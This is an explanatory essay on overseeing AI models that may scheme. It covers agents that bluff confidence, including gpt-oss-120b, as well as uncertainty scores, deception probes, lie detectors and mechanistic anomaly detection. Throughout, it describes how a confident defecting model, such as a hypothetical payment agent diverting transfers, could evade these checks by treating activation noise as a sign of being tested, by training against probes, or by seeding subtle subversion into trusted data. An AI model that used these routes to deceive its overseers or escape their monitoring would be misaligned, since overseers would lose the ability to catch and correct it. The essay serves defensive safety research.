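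Honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither player gains by changing behaviour. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would assume that any task with a high report was easy and attribute a failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no reputation if the task failed. But if all agents did this, a high report would no longer show that a task was easy.

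How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to overlook one failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task, however much it values the future. If one failure would lose her trust, the agent has to weigh the current fee against the next one. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task secures the current fee but has an 85% chance of failing and forfeiting the next. The agent bluffs every time if

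δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

which means δ above about 0.46. Arghal and colleagues call this the myopia threshold. In a narrow band of lower trust, delegation after a bluff costs the agent the next fee even if the task succeeds, so it always bluffs only if δ is above 0.5.

More patient agents still bluff, but not every time. If they never bluffed, the user would forgive every failure, and bluffing would again carry no penalty. They settle on a rate at which they gain as much from bluffing as from telling the truth. In the belief states where a single failure matters, the predicted rates ranged from 14% to 93%.

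The agent can also gain by calling an easy task hard, but only in the unusual case where the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents always give easy tasks a high report, so strategic agents can reverse the report's meaning only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. Even then, an agent that calls some easy tasks hard also exaggerates on some hard ones. Calling easy tasks hard differs from abstaining needlessly to make overseers relax a threshold, because the user's costs fix her threshold at 60%.

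### What a language model did in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. They stated the model's true chance of success in the prompt, so it had no uncertainty about its own ability. They also described the agent as "STRATEGIC" and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They tested 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty and ability, each with four values of δ, and ran each case 20 times on easy tasks and 20 times on hard ones.

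The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it claimed high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. The 56% rate was the lowest among five versions of the prompt run on the full set of cases. The other four produced rates between 62% and 86%, so the exact figure depends more on the prompt's wording than the general pattern does.

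Even so, gpt-oss-120b bluffed less than the theory predicted. In the 16 cases where bluffing every time was the only equilibrium, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. Before each choice, it had to state what it expected to earn from each report. When its estimates for the two reports differed, it chose the one with the higher expected earnings 95% of the time, so it was acting on its estimates. But those estimates were too pessimistic. It put the chance of delegation after a high report at 68% in cases where the user would certainly have delegated. It also expected failure to damage its reputation in cases where it would not have. A model that predicted the user better would probably have bluffed more.

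In a second test, the researchers asked the model 478 multiple-choice maths questions, some repeatedly, for 1,088 comparisons in total. For each comparison, the model answered once in a plain prompt and once inside the game, and it had to estimate its chance of being right.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
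| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. Average confidence rose by less than 0.04. The fall in the fourth row matters more for an abstention rule because it means the reports became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which moving the threshold can't fix. Inside the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those.

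Shi and colleagues list four ways to detect strategic deception, one of which is to change the incentive to deceive and see whether behaviour changes. This comparison changed the incentive, but the game prompt also told the model that it was strategic, so the result can't separate the effect of the payoff from the effect of that label.

### What the bluffing costs

Suppose every agent is strategic, half of the tasks are easy, and the agents bluff at the same rates as gpt-oss-120b. About 64% of high-confidence reports then come from easy tasks, and tasks with these reports succeed 59.6% of the time, just under the 60% needed to make delegation worthwhile. A user who takes the reports at face value ends up slightly worse off than if she had no agent. If she knows how the agents report, she stops delegating, which avoids that loss but also gives up the benefit of delegating easy tasks.

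Arghal and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation over all 100 combinations. They defined the gains from delegation as how much more the user would earn with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who believed the agent's reports lost 68% of those gains to its bluffing. Even if she had known exactly how the agent bluffed, she could have recovered only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed to recover the other 71%.

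The researchers calculated these losses rather than observing them. The experiment measured only the first round, and they assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, which accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. They also assumed that low-ability agents bluff as often as high-ability ones, although a smaller test found that they bluff less. The 68% and 71% figures both depend on these assumptions, but bluffing clearly destroys some information that scepticism can't restore.

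Low-confidence reports kept most of their value as evidence that a task is hard. In the example where half the tasks are easy, about 96% of low reports come from hard tasks. Overseers could therefore treat a model's stated doubt as a good reason to stop it, but not treat its stated confidence as sufficient reason to let it act.

### From fees to defection

A scheming model may need only one success. If so, it resembles a short-sighted agent in the Confidence Game, because it has little use for its reputation once it has what it wants. Suppose an opportunity is worth 100 ordinary fees and the next round offers one ordinary fee. The agent bluffs even if it puts 99% of the weight on the future, because the bluff is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84.

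A good record makes this worse, because a scheming model can report honestly on routine inputs for months until the user would forgive a failure and bluffing carries no penalty. Reputation also restrains the agent in the game only because the user sees its failures. If the payment agent honestly predicts that its diverted transfer will go through, and it does, the user sees no failure and a scoring rule has nothing to penalise.

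The defection inequality includes the value of waiting, so reputation could delay a defection without preventing it if the model expects better opportunities later.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models would bluff on their own. The researchers tested only one model, gave it the goal of earning fees, and told it that its reports didn't have to be true, so bluffing was close to following instructions. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody has to design such a goal, since training on human feedback can already produce manipulative behaviour. That is a reason to take the incentive seriously in commercial systems, but an incentive to get users to delegate more is very different from a lasting plan to defect. Training for honest confidence might keep a model from learning to bluff, but a model that already had a stake in the outcome could still depart from that training on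 the few inputs where acting would benefit it.

### Limiting what a hostile adviser can decide

If overseers can't ensure that a report is honest, they can limit how much depends on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who must decide which patients get a risky treatment and consults an AI that may want to help or to harm. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer chooses what information about the patients to give the AI, which then reports how that information relates to the need for treatment.

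Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats that group and earns an average of 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with what the designer knows. The designer then treats the larger group, in which nobody needs it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would have treated nobody and earned 0.

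Checking the report against known averages doesn't prevent this, just as a calibration check can't reveal whether a model's errors occur in the most harmful cases. The designer can instead limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of all patients from the other 99%, the AI can get at most that 1% wrongly treated. It can't credibly claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, because that would contradict the known 25%. Separating out a smaller share reduces the harm a hostile AI can do, but also the good an honest one can do.

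The protection depends on what the designer already knows. If half of the patients need treatment, the AI can plausibly argue for treating either the 1% or the 99%, so the designer faces a worse trade-off. Fudenberg and Liang show that as the designer worries more about the worst case, it is best to stop consulting the AI on one group of patients after another, starting with groups where the existing data already point clearly one way.

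This approach is attractive for abstention rules because it doesn't require anyone to detect the lie. Overseers could let the AI model's own confidence decide only a small share of cases and require other evidence for the rest. But Fudenberg and Liang's model treats every wrong treatment as equally bad, while a scheming AI would save its few defections for high-stakes actions. If its confidence could authorise just 1% of a million actions, that would still be 10,000, more than enough to include 20 defections.

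The limit therefore has to cover the damage each action could do as well as the number of actions. If a payment agent can make at most 50 transfers a day on the basis of its own report, each of up to $100, false confidence can cost at most $5,000 a day, however well the agent lies. Overseers can calculate this bound because they know the most each transfer can lose. It is much harder to calculate for an agent that writes software, because a series of small, harmless-looking changes could add up to a serious breach.

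## Can uncertainty read from the model's internals be gamed?

Overseers can also measure a model's uncertainty without asking it, by computing a score from the probabilities it assigns to its words, from how much its answers vary, or from its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. A model has less direct control over these scores than over a confidence report. But most of them measure doubt about the answer, and the payment agent that is 99% sure its diverted transfer will go through has almost none. A score can therefore fail to flag a defection because the model keeps the score low, or because the model is confident the defection will work.

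### Doubt in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can score how much doubt this reasoning contains. Of these uncertainty signals, this score is the closest to a confidence report, because the governed model writes the text being scored.

An agent that is sure of its transfer has no doubts to write down, so its score stays low. A monitor that looks for lies or bad intentions could still catch it if the agent writes out its plan. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested such a monitor on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. GPT-5.5 Pro read each transcript and rated its confidence that the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This figure is inflated because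 the researchers kept only cases where the hidden belief showed up in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score by averaging their negative logarithms over the T tokens of an answer:

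score = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

A higher score means less confidence. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.34. If all three have a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01.

The probability a model gives its answer reflects doubt about wording as well as facts, since a model that is certain about a city may still split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Switching on reasoning can also reverse what a high probability indicates. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning off and on. In some cases, a high probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with it on.

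A confident defection would barely raise this score. Once the payment agent has decided to divert the money, the tokens in the new account number are almost entirely predictable. The score could rise slightly if the agent defects only occasionally. Suppose it diverts 5% of the payments in situations like this one, and decides only as it writes the account number. The token where the diverted payment departs from the honest one then has a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.0 to the sum but raises the average over a 200-token message by just 0.015. Overseers could look at the least likely token instead of the average, although ordinary choices of wording also produce unlikely tokens. If the agent makes the decision earlier, in its reasoning, that token is no longer unlikely when it writes the final message.

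### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing what several answers mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and group together those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is

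H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the groups. In one of their examples, a model has to name the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If seven answers out of ten say G12C and three say G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten say G12C in ten different wordings, they form one group and the entropy is zero. It is also zero if all ten say G12D.

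Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They claim only that it detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They explicitly exclude errors that a model learned from bad data and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this exclusion matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC for token probabilities fell from between 0.65 and 0.86 to between 0.46 and 0.63. In larger models, errors that varied were much rarer,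 while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning it on made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match.

Stronger models increasingly repeat the same honest error across samples, so their errors look more like a confident defection, which is also the same in every sample and has an entropy of zero. A defecting model can get this score without detecting the sampling. Entropy would be higher for an indecisive model. For example, an agent that diverts the payment in one run out of ten has an entropy of 0.33. But a model with a stable goal would tend to make the same choice each time. The grouping of samples also has to separate the diverted payment from the honest one, and the two might differ only in an account number.

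### Variation under dropout and noise

Overseers can also run the model several times on the same input, randomly disturbing its activations each time, and count how often the answer changes. The uncertainty score is low if 19 of 20 runs agree and high if only 11 do.

The disturbance can be dropout or Gaussian noise. Dropout sets each number in a list of activations to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each number the same on average. With p = 0.5, the list (2, −1, 3, 4) might become (4, 0, 0, 8). Gaussian noise adds to each entry a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

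Mild noise may disrupt a firm plan no more than it disrupts a firm belief, so a confident defection won't necessarily raise this score. It might raise the score if the defection depends on a delicate step that the noise disrupts, such as recognising the opportunity. Researchers have already used noise in a model's weights to look for deliberate underperformance, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026).

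Their own experiments raise the possibility that a model could detect the measurement. They showed eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them. When asked which sentence was affected, every model was right about 80% of the time or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The researchers then showed a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. With no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most answered yes at least 66% of the time when the disturbance was dropout and at least 95.9% when it was noise. At the same strengths, the models still answered at least 95% of easy comprehension questions correctly, so confusion alone doesn't explain these results.

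Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Without examples, only two Qwen models got steadily better at it as the disturbance grew stronger, though most of the others learned it from a few labelled examples. This ability matters because some developers use dropout in training and switch it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training, whatever the prompt says. A scheming model could similarly take noise as a sign that overseers are measuring its uncertainty.

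However, this sign is of limited use to the model. Suppose the payment agent behaves honestly in 20 disturbed runs and diverts the money in the undisturbed one. Overseers who compare the undisturbed run with the others find a complete mismatch, so the score is high. To divert the money and still keep the score low, the agent has to divert it in all 21 runs, so noticing the noise gains it nothing. Noticing is more useful if overseers add noise only during tests, because the model can then tell that it is being tested. Overseers could remove that clue by adding the same noise to every run in deployment, but this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

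The experiments also don't show that a model that notices noise can exploit it. Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models directly about the disturbance and allowed only a one-token answer. Nothing in the results suggests that a model looks for noise unprompted, or that it can steady its own answers after finding it.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe takes the model's unmodified activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, and the labels determine what the probe detects.

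To train a probe that detects doubt, researchers can label each answer as right or wrong, or with its semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses the second method, so the probe estimates from one run what would otherwise take several samples. Probes trained on right and wrong answers can pick up errors that sampling misses. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for these probes. Self-consistent errors are harder for probes too. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. The scores improved when they added a probe on a second model that read the same answer.

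None of this helps with the payment agent, because it has no doubt for even a perfect probe to detect. A probe for dishonesty is instead trained to distinguish statements that a model believes from statements that it believes are false. If the agent claims that the overseers would approve of the transfer, it is lying, and its confidence that the transfer will go through does not hide the lie. Of the methods based on probabilities, samples or activations, only this kind of probe targets a model that is sure of its plan.

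### Lie detectors that failed on new lies

A detector trained on some lies may not recognise others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They used 12 settings that tempt models to lie, such as a chess game in which playing too well leads to shutdown. They typically asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the second was a lie. This check changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how hard it is to separate lies from confusion.

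The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied in it. These detectors were not activation probes. On the kinds of lies used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it was only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the original model. More varied training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging. However, one trained on false denials of the ability to draw with text characters did well on the chess lies, where the model also hides an ability.

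Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so it can't report it even after training. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, as when a model agrees with a user out of habit. A role-play prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its answer isn't a lie. In each case, the detector could score well by learning to recognize a particular setting. They note that their negative result applies only to fine-tuning on the model's outputs and that methods using internal representations might do better.

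Cooney and colleagues tested such methods, and many of them failed too. They compared lies requested by a prompt with lies trained into model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw for study. One of these treated its user as a woman, using feminine verb forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on the same underlying models.

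| Detector | What it reads | Lies requested by a prompt | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the fall comes from badly placed thresholds. The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained lies was still 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary text, which didn't suit the new models. The original 2025 study of this probe also had a threshold problem. It reported catching at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers, but the catch rate was 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected an error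 in the code.

A probe can also learn to detect the wrong thing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes detected a prompt that called for deception, whether or not the model then deceived anyone. A scheming model would have no such prompt. Probes trained on neutral examples also failed after trivial style changes, but adding just four styles to the training data let them handle styles they hadn't seen.

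### A probe that recognised hidden goals

The best recent results come from a much larger and more varied training set. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labelled each by whether it contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier. They trained linear probes and larger probes that combine activations from many layers and tokens. Other models wrote nearly all of the transcripts, so the model under test had little chance to influence the examples used to train its probe.

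A model can defect without saying anything false, so a lie detector would have no lie to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues solve this by adding a question after every action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, so the model can't choose a careful reply. The score is the difference between the probe's reading when the answer is "No" and its reading when the answer is "Yes".

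They tested the method on agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 0.980 on BashArena. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but needed much more computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on honest steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after a hidden task began than the monitor Kimi K3 did. The comparison isn't quite fair to the monitors, since commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 blocked many of the requests.

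These agents were following instructions, so the probes might still have been detecting the prompt. The tests with hidden goals are better evidence against that. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models with a goal trained into them, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't have. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth. The researchers had removed the reasoning, so no one could have told the two apart by reading the transcripts, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The median AUROC over all eight models was 0.908.

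A simpler method did just as well here. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probability that it would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny it. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913. The probe may have an advantage because training a model to deny its goal more firmly could change those probabilities without changing the activations the probe reads.

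The probe had a more serious limit with one model, which steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. When the prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. It caught only 2% of the false denials when the prompt described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with a free user. A scheming model might likewise show nothing unusual until it has an opportunity to defect, so overseers need to run the probe on each action in deployment as well as before release.

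False alarms are manageable if people can review them. Suppose a probe catches 70% of defections and flags 1% of honest actions. Among a million actions with 20 defections, it flags about 10,014, including 14 defections. That is about 1% of all actions, well within the 5% that people could review in the earlier example. A random audit of the same size would find 0.2 defections on average. A 70% chance of being stopped also exceeds the 53% needed to deter the model in the first calculation of when defection is worthwhile. It isn't clear that a probe would perform this well on a real scheming model, because nobody has such a model to test it on.

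### Can a model hide what its planning uses?

The best argument for probes is that a model may be unable to suppress the representations they read without spoiling its own plan. FAR.AI, the research group behind the Hollinsworth study, makes this argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model that lies only when it can get away with it has to keep track of the truth, what it has told people, and the difference between them. The payment agent must represent the overseers' likely objection to know what to hide from them. If it erased that representation, it might mention the transfer openly or contradict itself. FAR.AI calls such representations "load-bearing" and says that suppressing them tends to make models less capable.

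The argument requires that the plan uses the same information that the probe reads. But the probe might have learned to detect something that merely accompanies most lies in its training data, and a model could then deceive without it. The information could also take a form that a simple probe can't decode. And some lies don't need planning, since a model can learn to answer "No" by reflex to any question about its goals. This may explain the probe's worst result among the eight models, an AUROC of 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. The score rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of that behaviour, perhaps because the model was then using the relevant belief.

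The findings on noise suggest that models have some access to their own activations, but detecting a random disturbance is much easier than deliberately producing a precise change. To fool a probe it has never encountered, a model would have to know roughly what the probe measures and alter that without disrupting its plan, and it wouldn't see the resulting score.

### Why the probe should stay out of training

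This protection depends on how developers use the probe. If they fit a probe for dishonesty only after they finish training the model, then training didn't reward the model for scoring low on that probe. The probe may still miss a lie because it generalises badly.

If the developers use the probe's score as a training signal, a low score is less informative. Training can lower the score by making the model more honest or by changing its activations so that they conceal dishonesty from the probe, and the developers can't tell from the score which happened.

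A held-out probe can lose its value even if developers never train on its score. Suppose a probe has a 5% chance of missing a deceptive model, and a developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If every attempt produces a deceptive model and the probe's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who uses probes to guide training should therefore keep another one, fitted on different data, for the final decision and consult it rarely.

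Ordinary training may put less pressure on probes than this suggests. FAR.AI argues that this training acts mainly on a model's outputs and only indirectly on its internal representations. It also reports that models showed surprisingly little tendency to evade probes in one of its reinforcement learning experiments. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious. They didn't train any of their models to resist a detector, and they say such a test is needed before anyone relies on a probe for high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

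## Can a test for unusual reasons catch a confident defection?

Mechanistic anomaly detection might stop defections that uncertainty scores miss because the model is confident, or that lie detectors miss because it doesn't lie. It flags an output if the model arrived at it in a different way from outputs that people have already checked. The payment agent's diverted transfer may look like any other, but the agent chose the account number to serve its own goal instead of reading it from the invoice.

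Mark Xu, who worked on mechanistic anomaly detection at the Alignment Research Center, compared it to factory inspection in an interview with Filan (2023). An inspector who doesn't know what a bad widget looks like can still measure ordinary widgets and reject others that differ too much from them. The method applies the same idea to a model's reasoning, flagging inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are strange.

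### From an explanation to a flag

Paul Christiano's 2022 Alignment Research Center proposal starts from a set of trusted data on which the model is known to have behaved well. Let f(x) be a number that describes one property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it recommends a payment. On the trusted data, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. The first step is to explain this variation by tracing how the model's weights turn inputs into outputs. Pointing out that training rewarded good recommendations isn't enough, because that doesn't describe the computation that produces them. The second step is to take a new input x* and ask how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] the explanation covers.

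Suppose the payment agent rates each payment according to the formula

f = 60 + 30e + 35s,

where e is the strength of the evidence in the invoice, from −1 to 1, and s is 1 if the agent has decided to divert the money and 0 if it hasn't. The average rating on the trusted data is 60, and s is always 0 there, so e explains all of the variation. An honest payment with very strong evidence gets a rating of 90, and e accounts for the whole deviation of 30. A diverted payment with average evidence gets a rating of 95, and e accounts for none of the deviation of 35, so the test flags it.

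This calculation doesn't use the agent's confidence, so the method is suited to catching a confident defector. The test looks for a change in what causes the agent's ratings, from its beliefs about invoices on the trusted data to its strategy in a defection.

Real models have no such formula, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as an explanation for a large neural network. The center has been trying to formalise "heuristic arguments", which give reasons to expect a behaviour but can turn out to be wrong. It doesn't expect to prove why a model behaves as it does.

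### Leaving out rare mechanisms

A real model might produce the same output through many mechanisms, and overseers may not know which are bad. The center's proposal assumes only that the bad ones account for less than a small share, ε, of the behaviour on the trusted data. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour could then be the full set of good ones. The test flags a new output if at least one such set fails to explain it.

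For example, suppose an agent approves payments in three ways. On the trusted data, 70% of approvals come from matching a purchase order, 29.9% from recognising a regular supplier, and 0.1% from a mechanism that nobody understands. If ε is 0.5%, matching and recognition are enough to explain the trusted behaviour, so the test flags any approval that depends on the unknown mechanism. A person can then check whether that mechanism is harmless.

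The test fails if honest behaviour is spread over many rare mechanisms. If 1,000 honest mechanisms each produce 0.1% of the approvals and ε is also 0.1%, the test can leave out any one of them, so it flags every approval. A smaller ε solves this but requires cleaner trusted data. The test also needs limits on how it divides up an explanation. If it could drop any individual case, it could always drop the new one and flag it.

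Commenting on the proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner worried that judging a model's reasons would take a second AI, which might need a third to check it. Christiano replied that the Alignment Research Center wants to turn the search for explanations into a formal problem whose solutions are easy to verify. Overseers would then not have to trust whatever found the explanation. This answer works only if someone finds a suitable definition of an explanation.

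### Does a scheming model always act for the same reason?

A scheming model's good behaviour and its eventual defection both serve the same long-term goal. If the explanation of its good behaviour is that it always does whatever best serves that goal, that explanation also applies to the defection.

Filan put a version of this objection to Xu. Suppose an AI plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then take over. It consults the same plan and checks the date every day. On day 50 it goes through the same steps, and only the result of the date check is different.

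Xu replied that any good explanation of the AI's behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation fails. Christiano gave a similar answer when Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might drive all of a model's outputs in training, perhaps because the model had read about the test. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or defect, and always chooses the truth on the trusted data. Replacing its decision with a fixed "tell the truth" would not change its behaviour there, so an explanation that holds the decision fixed covers all of the trusted behaviour but can't explain a later lie. The broader explanation, that the model serves its own goal, covers the lie as well. But the test flags an output if any sufficiently complete explanation of the trusted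 data fails on it, so the lie is still flagged.

In the payment formula, s could result from elaborate planning on every input. As long as s is always 0 on the trusted data, an explanation can treat it as a constant.

This is a good reply if the decision is constant on the trusted data. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that a deceptive model might have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed. Suppose it did so on one trusted input in 1,000, and ε is one in 10,000. An explanation that holds the decision fixed then covers only 99.9% of the behaviour, less than the required 99.99%. Every acceptable explanation therefore has to include the model's strategic decision, so the test may no longer flag a defection that results from it.

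A model could try to cause this on purpose, but it would have to act on its strategy in many cases that overseers had checked and judged clean. This takes much more preparation and leaves more evidence than a single confident defection.

Flagging every constant that changes also causes false alarms. Xu's example is a model that has only processed dates before a certain year and then receives a later one. He divides the problem into two cases. If new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, the test can flag every mechanism that didn't appear on the trusted inputs, and only about one honest input in a million will trigger it. This would deal with a model that defects at random once in a trillion inputs. If the world changes, this limit on false alarms no longer applies, and the test needs a way to identify which changes matter.

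Xu hopes that the test could separate good behaviour from bad by recognising familiar methods. A model that adds larger numbers than before, using the same procedure, shouldn't trigger it, while an AI journalist that starts inventing its reports should. Filan doubted that this would work. Someone who learns a new board game reasons in the same way as before only in a very abstract sense, and in that sense a model that waits for a chance to take over and then takes it could also be reasoning in the same way as before.

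### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained eight language models on 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answer as well as they can if the prompt mentions Alice, but follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 46 = 87.

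The researchers fitted an anomaly detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The detector took readings from probes at every layer of the model and measured how far they were from their average on Alice's easy questions, taking into account which readings normally rise and fall together. If two readings normally move together, a high one paired with a low one can stand out even when each is within its normal range.

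The best version had an average AUROC of 0.94, so a random Bob question got a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question 94% of the time. It was almost perfect on arithmetic but reached only 0.78 on a set of science questions. Bob's faulty rules often give the right answer, and those cases counted as anomalies too, so the average doesn't mean that the detector caught 94% of wrong answers. The detector could also have scored well just by picking up on the absence of Alice's name.

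Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made that shortcut harder to use. They gave each role 16 names, fitted the detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on unseen names. With one of their main detectors, the extra names made detection harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder. None of the many detectors they tried worked well across both models and all tasks. Among those fitted only to trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model. The table gives the average over detectors for four tasks on which both models had learned the quirk.

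| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Judging whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The city questions were an unusually severe test, because the right answer was nearly always "yes" for the easy cities and "no" for the hard ones. The reviews did not have this pattern, but the average detector still did no better than guessing on them.

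These AUROC scores can be roughly converted into the share of defections an abstention rule would catch. If the anomaly scores of honest and dishonest actions follow bell curves of equal width, and people can review 5% of honest actions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 71% of defections, compared with 43% at 0.85 and 26% at 0.76. In the first calculation of when defection is worthwhile, the model waited only if its chance of being stopped was above 53%, so only the 2023 score of 0.94 would deter it.

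Combining detectors may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks, even when they calculated their scores differently. Detectors that estimated how changes to the activations would affect the answer were more independent. They were worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed. Simply merging the two kinds didn't improve the results.

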